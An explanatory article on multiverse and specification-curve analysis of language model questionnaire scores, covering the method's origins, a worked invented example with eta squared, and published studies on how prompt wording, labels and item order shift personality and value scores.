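# Prompt-multiverse and specification-curve analysis of language model questionnaire results

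## What is a prompt multiverse, and why run one?

A prompt multiverse is the set of defensible ways of giving a questionnaire to a language model, together with the scores they produce. Researchers give language models personality inventories, value surveys and opinion polls, and treat the score as a description of the model. But the score also depends on the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers, and a paper typically reports only one of many equally suitable prompts. Running the whole set shows how much the score changes when only the presentation of the questionnaire changes. A specification curve plots all the results in order of size, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one.

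### One item, two prompts

The Big Five Inventory is a standard personality questionnaire for people. Its 44 items are short statements, such as "Is talkative", that measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To give this item to a language model, one researcher could announce a psychological evaluation, ask how much the statement applies to the model, request a single number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and advise it to guess if unsure. Another could leave out the announcement, reword the item as "Has a lot to say", ask how accurately it describes the model, and request a letter from A to E. Neither version is a mistake, and *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) adapted the parts of both from earlier studies.

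There is reason to doubt that a model that answers 4 to the first prompt will answer D to the second, although it should. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes a case from moral psychology in which GPT models had seemed to value saving more lives and to put humans before animals. Oh and Demberg reversed many of these preferences by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Wording and format also affect people's answers, but Schwager and colleagues had no human control group, so they could not measure how models compare with people.

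Suppose a paper reports a model's extraversion as 3.9 out of 5. This is a trait score, the average of the model's answers to all the items that measure one trait. The answer to a single item is an item score. The model answers on an agreement scale, also called a Likert scale, which runs from strong disagreement to strong agreement. To get this score, the researcher had to choose a system prompt (text placed before the conversation, often to assign the model a role), an instruction (the explanation of the task), a wording for each item, a set of answer labels and a temperature. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. At zero the model always gives its most probable answer, and at higher settings less probable answers are more common.

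The researcher must also choose how to score the replies. If a reply contains no usable answer, the researcher can drop it, ask again or count it as a refusal. Researchers can also work without written replies, as Schwager and colleagues did by using the probability that the model assigned to each of the five labels.

Each of these choices is a dimension of the multiverse, and each option within a dimension is a variant. A specification fixes one variant on every dimension. The number of specifications is the product of the number of variants on each dimension, so it grows quickly. Schwager and colleagues gave 13 small open-weight models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) a persona, which is a short description of a person to play. They wrote five variants each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the item's wording and the answer labels. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for one item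 and one persona. Five personas bring the total to 3,125 prompts per item, and to 137,500 for one model to complete the Big Five Inventory. They did the same with the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They did not vary the order of the answer options or whether the persona appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, either of which would have multiplied the total again.

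### Where the method comes from

Psychologists and statisticians developed multiverse analysis for human data, after other laboratories failed to repeat a run of published findings. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop and whom to exclude. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, or average them, found a false effect 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 61% when the researcher could also recruit more participants after a first look, control for gender and drop one of three conditions. They also used this kind of freedom in a real experiment with 20 students to produce a significant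 result, in which those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song.

Those simulations describe someone who tries several analyses. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem if different data would have led to a different analysis. Write T for a statistical test, y for the data and φ for the analysis choices. If the researcher fixed the choices beforehand, the test is T(y; φ) and has its stated error rate. A researcher who is fishing computes many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither, and instead compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. This can easily happen when researchers write prompts. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes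 that they often refine a prompt in response to the model's outputs, so the final run looks like one clean test even though earlier answers shaped it.

One response is to run all the reasonable analyses and report them together. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing transparency*, named this a multiverse analysis and tried it on a published claim that fertility affects women's religiosity in opposite directions depending on whether they are single. The original study of 275 women had reported the interaction with a p value of 0.012. Steegen et al. took the same raw data and listed the choices the original researchers could have made, drawing where possible on those researchers' other papers. The list included five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to estimate the next period, three ways to sort women into single and attached, three rules on cycle length and two on how certain a woman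 had to be of her dates. These choices make 180 combinations, of which 60 were internally inconsistent. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a significant result. In a second study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a closely related method in *Specification Curve*. They proposed running all "reasonable" specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. Their best-known example is a study that found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had challenged the finding with a series of alternative analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications on the hurricane data, and the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most of the estimates pointed in the original direction, but very few were statistically significant.

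The two methods have nearly the same procedure but different aims. Steegen et al. wanted transparency, so that readers could see how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on. They offered no single value to sum up the evidence and no threshold for calling an effect robust. Simonsohn and colleagues also wanted to display the results, but they added a joint test of how inconsistent all the specifications, taken together, are with there being no effect. FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* distinguishes the methods by their type of plot and by this use of inferential statistics. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since Steegen et al. did suggest averaging the p values as a first step for anyone who wants a summary.

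Methodologists still disagree about what a multiverse is for. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish people who interpret the distribution of results by itself from people who insist on reading each result together with the choices that produced it. They cite an analysis of political science research that ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that the field's findings lack robustness. A critic replied that many of the specifications lacked good justification, and that the estimates became more stable once most of those were removed. Linde and colleagues also warn that the most frequent estimate in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other. That warning applies to questionnaires too, since most of a researcher's prompts might put a model's extraversion near 3.9 only because the researcher wrote many similar prompts.

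### Collecting new answers instead of reanalysing old ones

In the fertility study, the women answered once, so Steegen et al. could redefine the fertile window without changing the responses. In a prompt multiverse, the model has to answer the questionnaire again whenever the labels or instruction change. Each specification therefore has its own data, and data collection becomes one of the choices under study.

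This has some precedent in research on people. *The Multiverse of Methods* proposes building a multiverse from real datasets that were collected in different ways, and applies the idea to 19 studies on decisions to shoot. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a recent guide to multiverse analysis, likewise places discretionary choices in data collection as well as in processing and analysis. With human participants, the approach requires many existing studies or the money to run new ones. With a language model, Vaccaro writes, a further configuration costs "seconds and pennies". An ordinary project can therefore run hundreds of specifications, but it can also easily try many prompts and publish only one.

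In a reanalysis, two specifications can disagree only because the researcher handled the same data differently. When a questionnaire is run twice, the results can differ because the prompt changed or because the model, at a temperature above zero, happened to produce another answer. To tell these causes apart, the researcher needs repeat runs of the same specification, which differ only through sampling randomness. Reading the label probabilities directly, as Schwager and colleagues did, removes this sampling noise. Comparing scoring rules is still reanalysis, since anyone can apply several of them to one set of stored replies.

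A harder problem is determining what stays the same between specifications. Rewording a question for a human doesn't change the respondent, but Schwager and colleagues point out that a language model's prompt and weights together are both the measuring instrument and the respondent. A new system prompt may therefore create what is in effect a different respondent, in which case a change in the answers would not indicate a flaw in the measurement. The spread (how much a score varies across specifications) counts against a measurement only if the variants are equivalent, meaning that they ask the same question of the same respondent.

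The quantity of interest is often different too. The fertility and hurricane studies each estimated an effect, which can naturally be compared with zero, but a model's extraversion score has no such point of comparison. Researchers usually want to know whether the score would stay roughly the same under other reasonable prompts, and whether one model would still score above another.

Choosing one prompt in advance and sticking to it would stop a researcher from searching for a convenient result. But the choice would still be arbitrary, and the researcher still wouldn't know whether the result depends on it. Steegen et al. made the same point about preregistration, the practice of committing publicly to a plan before collecting data.

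### The model's own answers and simulated respondents

Researchers give questionnaires to language models for two different purposes. Some want to describe the model's own behaviour, such as how agreeable its answers are or which political opinions it tends to endorse. Others want the model to imitate people, so that its answers can stand in for those of survey participants. Lin calls the first purpose "behavioural characterization" and the second "human simulation".

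Prompts for the two purposes can look very different. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) is an example of simulation. Its system prompt tells the model to role-play a specific person, lists that person's answers to 20 Big Five items (such as how strongly they agree that they have a vivid imagination), and then requests the answers that person would give to a different questionnaire. A prompt for the first purpose doesn't describe a person to role-play. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers both purposes with the same material. Its main analysis gives 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and it compares neutral prompts with prompts that request a simulated human.

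Much of the research on prompt effects comes from simulation, where researchers can check a model's answers against human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reexamines a highly cited study that used simulated respondents, and compares the associations between variables in the simulated data with those in the human data. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration, so some configurations were worse than others for that purpose. Researchers have no human data against which to check a model's own extraversion, so they cannot rank a specification that yields 3.2 against one that yields 4.1 in this way. Lin therefore asks that simulation claims be supported by a match with human data that persists under harmless prompt changes, and that claims about the model itself be supported by evidence that the score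 reflects the trait in question and was not produced by the testing conditions.

Evidence from simulated people therefore applies only partly to a model's own answers. Both kinds of prompt contain labels and instructions, so if switching from numbers to letters changes the answers of simulated people, that is a good reason to test the same switch without a persona. The size of the change may differ, however. A detailed persona might keep the answers stable across formats, while a vague one might leave them more dependent on the instruction. Schwager and colleagues say their own personas may contain too little information about personality to anchor the answers, which would exaggerate the influence of the prompt. They also compare the effect of rewording with the difference between five personas. For a model answering as itself, the corresponding comparison is with the differences between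 models.

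## How is a specification curve built from questionnaire scores?

To build a specification curve, the researcher gives the model the questionnaire under each combination of variants, reduces each run to one number, and plots the numbers in sorted order. The steps before plotting require most of the judgement, and a mistake in them can look just like a prompt effect in the curve.

In an invented example, two models, A and B, answer the extraversion items of the Big Five Inventory under two system prompts, two instructions and two sets of answer labels. The researcher wants to know which model scores higher.

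### Choosing the quantity of interest

In the guide by Short et al., researchers choose the number they want to examine before they list any variants. For a questionnaire, this is usually either one model's trait score or the difference between two models' scores, and a prompt change can affect one much more than the other. Suppose two models score 3.6 and 3.4 with number labels, and letter labels lower both scores by 0.4. Each model's score depends heavily on the labels, but the difference is still 0.2. A shift that affects all models equally is a shared prompt effect, and subtracting the scores removes it. The difference keeps only the shifts that affect one model more than the other, which are model-by-prompt interactions.

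Researchers should plot trait scores to describe one model and score differences to compare two. For each difference, both models must answer under exactly the same specification.

Some published curves treat the model as one more dimension. Vaccaro did this in a demonstration on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The design crossed nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, while people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A curve like this suits a general claim about language models, but it can't show how stable the result is for any one model, because its spread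 combines the effects of the prompt with differences between models and between questions. In the invented example, the models are part of the quantity of interest (A's score minus B's), so they are not a dimension.

### Crossing the variants and dropping combinations

Next the researcher lists the dimensions and writes the variants for each. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude duplicates, which are easier to recognise in statistics than in prompts. The transformations log(x+1) and log(x+1.1) are nearly identical, but a line break that no human respondent would notice may change a language model's answers.

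In the invented example, the system prompt is either absent or a one-sentence description of the model as a helpful assistant. The instruction is to rate either how much each statement applies to the model or how accurately it describes the model. The answer labels are either the numbers 1 to 5 or the letters A to E. Crossing these options gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications.

Some combinations may be impossible. An instruction to reply with a number from 1 to 5 makes no sense above a list of lettered options, and some models do not accept a system prompt. Short et al. advise researchers to judge each combination as a whole, because two choices that work separately can fail together. They also advise researchers to report which combinations they removed and why.

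Rewriting a variant is often better than dropping combinations. An instruction to reply with "the label of your answer" works with both number and letter labels, so it keeps all eight specifications. If one of the two instructions worked only with numbers, dropping the mismatched combinations would leave four specifications with number labels and two with letters, and any average would lean towards the results with numbers.

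When the full set of specifications is too large to run, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest drawing a random subset of, say, a few thousand. Random selection matters because a researcher who picks the subset by hand could favour prompts likely to give a particular result.

### From replies to trait scores

Each specification produces many replies, and the researcher needs a rule for extracting the answer from each one. A model might reply "4", "I'd go with 4", or "As an AI I have no personality, but 4 or 5". A program that takes the first digit scores all three as 4. A stricter program accepts only the first reply and treats the other two as missing.

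Letter labels can cause their own extraction errors. A program that looks for the first capital letter from A to E would find the "A" in "As an AI" and record strong disagreement. This error can occur only with letter labels, so on the curve it would look as if the model answered differently when the options had letter labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that studies use many different extraction procedures and often do not report which one.

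The researcher also needs a rule for handling refusals. Suppose a model answers 4 on six of the eight extraversion items, after any reverse-scoring, and refuses the other two. Dropping the refusals gives a trait score of 4.0, while replacing them with the midpoint of 3 gives (6 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 3.75. Asking the two items again might give a third score. Dropping and replacing both use the stored replies, so including both rules adds a dimension to the analysis without any new runs. Vaccaro's two outlier rules also reuse the same data, so the 2,430 specifications needed only 1,215 experimental set-ups.

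Sometimes a whole specification fails, for example because one system prompt makes a model refuse nearly every item. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, argue that researchers should report failed combinations, which published papers usually omit. With a specification curve, the researcher can state how many specifications gave no usable score and which variants they shared. If two of eight specifications fail and the other six are positive, omitting the failures could turn "six of eight positive" into "six of six".

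The researcher converts the answers from every label set to the same numeric scale, so that A becomes 1 if it stands for strong disagreement. Some items run in the opposite direction from the trait. Agreement with "Is reserved" indicates low extraversion, so on a five-point scale the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, and a 2 becomes a 4. The researcher then averages the items and any repeat runs, so that each specification contributes one number.

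A trait score can be the average of the items or, as Short et al. mention, their first principal component, which is the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation in the answers as possible. Both scores are common in research on people. Short et al. use them as an example of methods that are each defensible but not interchangeable. Putting both on one curve would mix a change of prompt with a change in what the score means.

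### Sorting and reading the results

For each of the eight specifications, the researcher subtracts B's trait score from A's. In the invented example, the differences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 with number labels and −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 with letter labels. The table below arranges them like a specification curve, in order of size, with a dot for each variant used.

| Invented data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
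|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A minus B** | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No system prompt | ● | ● | | ● | | ● | | |
| "Helpful assistant" | | | ● | | ● | | ● | ● |
| "Applies to you" | ● | | ● | ● | | | ● | |
| "Describes you" | | ● | | | ● | ● | | ● |
| Numbers 1 to 5 | | | | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Letters A to E | ● | ● | ● | | ● | | | |

Each column of the table is one specification. A figure would plot the top row as points rising from left to right, usually with a line at zero and an interval around each point. The largest difference, 0.9, comes from the specification with the helpful-assistant prompt, the "describes you" instruction and number labels.

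Each row shows where the results for one variant fall. The dots for numbers are mostly on the right and those for letters mostly on the left, so the labels affect the results a good deal. The dots for the two instructions are more evenly mixed.

Three summaries usually accompany the plot. The median difference is 0.25, halfway between the fourth and fifth results, and here the mean is also 0.25. The differences range from −0.3 to 0.9. Six of the eight (75%) are positive, the same sign as the median.

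The grid is more exact than any of these figures. With number labels, A scores higher under all four combinations of system prompt and instruction. With letter labels, A scores higher with a system prompt and B scores higher without one. A researcher who had used only number labels could have varied everything else and still concluded that A always scores higher.

Real curves are rarely this tidy. In the hurricane study, a negative estimate required an unusual combination of choices about control variables and the type of regression. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that someone who wanted a negative result could have reported twenty such specifications out of the 1,728. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a curve of 4,392 specifications that AI agents produced while analysing survey data on immigration and support for welfare. The specifications differed on seven dimensions,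 and no single choice fully separated the positive results from the negative ones.

Large curves also become hard to read. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the highest and lowest hurricane estimates and a random 200 of the others. In *IPMAN*, Linde and colleagues redrew the hurricane curve with just 144 specifications and concluded that readers could still barely match an estimate to the choices behind it. They propose using a decision tree that shows only the choices that change the estimate most. For a prompt multiverse with hundreds of specifications, a tree or a table of averages for each variant may be more useful than the full grid.

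### Eta squared: how much each dimension explains

The dots suggest that the labels matter most. Eta squared (η²) puts a number on this. It is the share of the total variation across specifications that goes with one dimension:

η² = sum of squares for the dimension / total sum of squares

The total sum of squares measures how far the individual results lie from their mean. In the invented example, the researcher subtracts the mean of 0.25 from each of the eight differences, squares each deviation and adds up the squares, which gives 0.96.

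For the labels, the researcher replaces each difference with the average for its label set and repeats the calculation. The average is 0.50 with numbers and 0.00 with letters. Both are 0.25 away from the overall mean, so each of the eight specifications contributes 0.25² = 0.0625, and the sum is 0.50. Eta squared for the labels is 0.50 / 0.96 = 0.52, or 52%.

The same calculation gives 33% for the system prompt (0.32 / 0.96) and 13% for the instruction (0.125 / 0.96). The remaining 2% comes from interactions between dimensions, such as an instruction that has a larger effect with numbers than with letters. The shares add up without overlapping because every variant appears equally often with every variant of the other dimensions. They can overlap if the researcher drops combinations. In data from a real model, the remainder could also include sampling randomness.

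Eta squared is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the size of the spread. If all eight differences were a tenth as large, the labels would still explain 52% of the variance, although the largest difference would be only 0.09. Eta squared should therefore appear next to the range or the standard deviation, which is 0.35 in the invented example.

The 52% also applies only to the quantity that the researcher plotted, so here it describes how the labels change the gap between A and B. The labels could move both models' scores by a full point in the same direction without increasing that percentage.

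### A published example with simulated voters

Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied this kind of analysis to language models that stand in for survey respondents. They wanted to know whether the simulated respondents would show a partisan gap (a difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers) whichever defensible prompt a researcher used. They used six models and three items from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. Their dimensions were the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

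The multiverse had 2,592 cells, and the analysis covered 600 specifications. The abstract doesn't explain how these numbers are related. The most natural reading is that the multiverse fully crosses the six models with 432 configurations of the other dimensions (6 × 432 = 2,592), and that the 600 specifications are a sample of about 23% of those cells. If so, the results describe the whole multiverse only to the extent that the sample was random.

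The partisan gap pointed in the same direction in 95% of specifications on two of the items and in 83% on the third. Significance tests by Crainic and colleagues also supported a gap on every item. A researcher who had used only one of these prompts would therefore very probably have found a gap in the same direction, particularly on the first two items. The personas may account for some of this agreement if they push the answers in a partisan direction.

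The most influential dimension varied by item. On gun control, question framing explained about two and a half times as much variation as the choice among six models (eta squared of 0.160 versus 0.065). On the other two items, the choice of model explained the most variation.

Even on gun control, the largest share explained by a single dimension was only 0.160, and no other dimension explained more than 0.065. If their shares do not overlap, all six together could explain at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485 of the variation. At least half would then come from combinations of choices or from randomness in the answers. Changing one dimension at a time from a single starting prompt would miss the part that comes from combinations.

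### How curves are misread

In the invented example, 75% of the differences are positive. This figure counts only prompts that the researcher chose to write, so it does not mean that A is more extraverted than B with a probability of 75%. Short et al. reserve probabilities for the uncertainty within one analysis, which comes from limited data. Linde and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of probability" for mistaking such a percentage for a probability. They consider the risk greatest with density plots, which show how often each result occurs but leave out the choices behind it.

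The summary results depend on which variants the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher adds a third label set to the example, the numbers 1 to 5 in brackets, and both models respond to it exactly as they did to plain numbers. With the resulting twelve specifications, the median rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the share of positive differences rises from 75% to 83%. If the researcher instead adds lower-case letters, and the models treat them like capitals, the median falls to 0.15 and the share to 67%. The models' behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the number of similar prompts has changed. Eta squared has the same weakness, since adding one extreme label set would raise the share of variance that the labels explain.

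The specifications are also not independent observations. Any two of the eight may share a system prompt, an instruction or a label set, and results that share an influential choice tend to agree. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.13 around the mean difference of 0.25, but it assumes that the eight differences are an independent random sample. Short et al. warn that this kind of overlap can make a result look more robust than it is. A valid test has to account for the shared choices.

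The curve rises from left to right because the scores are sorted, so a slope alone is no evidence of a prompt effect. Even eight repeat runs of a single specification would produce a rising curve at a temperature above zero. One way to check for a prompt effect is to plot repeat runs beside the main curve, or to draw an interval around each point that reflects sampling randomness.

Specifications can agree on the direction of a difference and still get its size wrong. Crainic and colleagues found the same partisan direction in most specifications, but on the items they considered well posed, the simulated gap was about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real voters. A high share of same-sign results would support a claim that the simulated parties differ in the expected direction, but not an estimate of how far apart real voters are.

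## How far do personality scores move when the prompt changes?

In four older models, Big Five trait scores varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers to single items also vary, by 0.3 points or more even in very large models. Researchers disagree about whether results like these show that the scores are reliable or unreliable.

### 2,500 ways to give one questionnaire

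In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) built an early prompt multiverse around the Big Five Inventory. They crossed five instructions from earlier papers, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five sets of answer labels and two orders of the answer options, for a total of 2,500 settings. They later extended the work to newer models.

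The temperature was zero throughout. In every setting, the items were shuffled and presented 17 to 27 at a time, so each result includes the effect of one random item order. That effect seems to be small on average. In a check with 100 of the settings, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average trait scores differed by at most 0.17 points between the original order and random orders.

The table gives the standard deviation of each trait score across the 2,500 settings. The last row is the standard deviation between individuals in a large human sample.

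| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues judged GPT-3.5-Turbo reliable, partly because its scores varied significantly less than people's on every trait. (Their text gives standard deviations of 0.3 or 0.4 for the model, but the variance ratios they report fit their table better.) They classed 77 of its 2,500 results, about 3%, as outliers. Nearly all came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that used the numerals 1 to 5 and a descending scale, where 1 means strong agreement. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble connecting the numbers with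 their meanings in those languages. The other three models had outlier rates of 4.2% to 5.6%.

They also called GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro consistent, because these models' answers clustered in one region of the possible scores, and described LLaMA-3.1-8B as less consistent. The standard deviations do not support that grouping. GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied more than LLaMA's on four of the five traits, and more than people's on three.

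### What averaging over items removes

A trait score can be steadier than the item scores behind it. How much steadier depends on whether the items move independently or together.

Suppose that a change of prompt shifts all the items of a trait by a common amount, with standard deviation c across prompts, and shifts each item by a further independent amount, with standard deviation e. For a trait with k items, the standard deviations are:

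item score: √(c² + e²)

trait score: √(c² + e²/k)

If the common shift has a standard deviation of c = 0.3 and the independent noise in each item has one of e = 0.4, each of the eight extraversion items in the Big Five Inventory has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trait score has one of √(0.09 + 0.02) = 0.33. The trait score's standard deviation would be 0.5/√8 = 0.18 if all the item variation were independent noise, and 0.5 if it were all a common shift, because averaging doesn't reduce a shift that every item shares.

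The common shift here is measured after reverse-scoring. A prompt that makes the model agree more with everything therefore raises the scores of ordinary items and lowers those of reversed ones. Extraversion has five ordinary and three reversed items, so a shift of 0.4 towards agreement on each item raises the trait score by only (5 − 3)/8 × 0.4 = 0.1. A prompt that makes the model describe itself as more outgoing raises the scores of all eight items.

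Varying less than people do doesn't show that a model's answers are consistent, because random answers would also vary less. A program that picks a number from 1 to 5 at random for every item has an item-level standard deviation of 1.41. Averaged over the eight to ten items of a Big Five trait, that falls to between 0.45 and 0.50, well below the human figures of 0.7 to 0.9. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were clearly not random, but the evidence for this is that its averages were far from the midpoint of 3 (4.31 for openness and 2.35 for neuroticism).

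GPT-4-Turbo's trait scores vary too much to be explained by independent noise in each item. An item's standard deviation on this scale can be at most 2, when half the answers are 1 and half are 5. Even then, averaging ten independent openness items would give a trait score with a standard deviation of 2/√10 = 0.63. The observed value was 0.87, so many items must have moved together.

This can happen if the model reads the scale backwards in some settings, which turns a score of 4.5 into 1.5. If it did so in 5% of settings and never changed its answers otherwise, the standard deviation would be 0.65. The standard deviation alone may therefore not show whether scores shift across all settings or are badly wrong in only a few. But backward reading can't fully explain GPT-4-Turbo's variation. It would barely change a score near the midpoint, yet openness, which averaged 3.77, varied more than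 conscientiousness, which averaged 4.50.

### Early studies that found the tests unreliable

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) based the conclusion in their title, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, on only six prompts. They took three prompts from published studies and added a version of each with the answer scale reversed. They then gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a Big Five questionnaire with 60 items per trait.

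Under the three original prompts, ChatGPT's openness was 4.48, 3.32 and 2.57. The scores differ by almost two points, even though averaging over 60 items should have removed most independent noise. The other traits also fell between the first prompt and the third, by 1.0 to 2.1 points, including neuroticism, which fell from 4.27 to 2.52. When desirable and undesirable traits fall together, the prompt has probably changed how the model uses the answer scale more than how it describes itself.

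The third prompt defined 1 as agreement and 5 as disagreement, and its reversed version swapped the two. If a model gave the same numbers regardless of the definitions, its two scores for each trait would add up to 6. ChatGPT's add up to between 5.90 and 6.17 on all five traits. It seems to have largely ignored which end of the scale meant agreement, so a good part of this spread comes from a failure to follow the instruction.

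Gupta and colleagues based their conclusion on significance tests. For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts were significant, as were between 19 and 26 of 30 for the Llama 2 models. The tests show that the scores differ, but not by how much. The standard deviations printed beside the trait scores describe how much the 60 items differ from one another under a single prompt, not how much the scores vary across prompts.

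Huang and colleagues responded that they had used averages, while Gupta's group had taken the most likely answer from 5 or 10 samples. But Gupta's group say they set the temperature to 0.01, and mention taking 5 or 10 samples only as an alternative that would give the same answers.

A better explanation is that the two groups compared different things. The 2,500 settings include all three of Gupta's instructions, and the average score for each instruction was within 0.14 points of the average for the others. But each of those averages covers 500 settings, in which the effects of labels, wording and language can cancel out. Gupta's group compared single specifications that differed in instruction, labels and layout together. A researcher who runs a questionnaire with one prompt faces this variation between single specifications. The questionnaires also differed, and the versions of ChatGPT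 may have too.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, turned 39 psychological questionnaires into 693 yes-or-no questions for 17 models. They counted how many individual answers stayed the same after a change to the prompt, so their results can't be converted to scale points. Trivial changes, such as an extra space or "Response" in place of "Answer", left 88% to 95% of GPT-4's answers unchanged. Several smaller models were no more consistent than chance under some of these changes. Falcon-7B stopped giving valid answers altogether when a space followed the final colon.

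They also swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", replaced them with "True" and "False", and reversed the meaning of the statements in two ways. A consistent model should keep its answer in the first two cases and change it in the others. Reversed statements were the hardest, and 10 of the 15 models in this test scored near or below chance. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 0.6 on all four checks, a lenient threshold that allows four inconsistent answers in ten.

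In their reply, Huang and colleagues attributed these results to the use of smaller, less capable models. That explanation is fair for most of the 17 models, and the two GPT models passed. But GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied widely in their own data, so a more capable model may not always be steadier.

### PERSIST: one questionnaire in 250 orders

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a larger test called PERSIST, which uses the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, 71 items in total. The abstract reports 25 open-source models, but the methods section lists 29, including two closed Claude models. Six of those 29 were used only in an experiment on reasoning, which leaves 23 for the other comparisons.

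In the main experiment, each model answered the items one by one in a single conversation, so it could see its earlier answers. The researchers repeated this with 250 random item orders at temperature 0, kept everything else the same, and calculated the standard deviation of the 250 answers to each item. Larger models' answers varied less, but the standard deviation stayed above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. The methods list only one model of that size for this experiment, Llama 3.1 405B, but the figure legends also include DeepSeek-V3.

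An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if the model answers 4 in nine out of ten item orders and 5 in the tenth. If every item varied this much, an eight-item trait score would vary by about 0.11 if the items moved independently, and by at most 0.3 if they moved together. GPT-3.5-Turbo's extraversion score varied by 0.43 across the 2,500 settings. The scores that Tosato and colleagues call unstable in the largest models may therefore be steadier than those that Huang's group call reliable. However, PERSIST changed only the item order in this experiment.

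Tosato and colleagues also doubt that the improvement with size reflects more stable behaviour. Larger models gave more extreme trait scores, and an answer near the end of the scale has less room to vary.

Further experiments changed other parts of the procedure:

- **Paraphrasing.** The researchers used 100 rewordings of each item, which a language model wrote and two of them checked. Compared with shuffling alone, rewording increased the variability of the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. It made no significant difference to the 19 smaller ones, perhaps because their answers already varied so much with the order.
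- **Conversation history.** Seeing earlier questions and answers made the four large models more consistent and the smaller ones much less so.
- **Adapted items.** Some items make little sense for a language model, so the researchers rewrote them. "Is depressed, blue", for example, became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so unsuitable items do not explain the instability.
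- **Reasoning.** Answers varied more when Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned before answering. In the GPT-OSS models, variability rose with the amount of reasoning.

The researchers attribute the last result to a model producing different justifications in different runs and then reaching different answers. But they ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. A long chain of reasoning gives random sampling many more chances to change the outcome than a one-number reply does. Repeating the runs with a fixed item order would show how much of the increase comes from sampling rather than item order.

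Several results changed between versions of the paper, so the exact figures need some caution. In the first version, by Tosato and colleagues (2025), the standard deviation of the largest models was above 0.4, and reordering alone shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale. The conference version lowered the first figure to 0.3 and dropped the second. In the first version, which did not include the GPT-OSS and Claude models, reasoning had no significant overall effect on variability with the original questionnaires. Larger models varied less in both versions.

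### Values questionnaires and newer models

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with a values questionnaire called the PVQ-40. It contains 40 short descriptions of people who hold values such as security or benevolence, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar it is to each person. The models answered under five versions of the prompt, and the researchers ran each version ten times with shuffled items.

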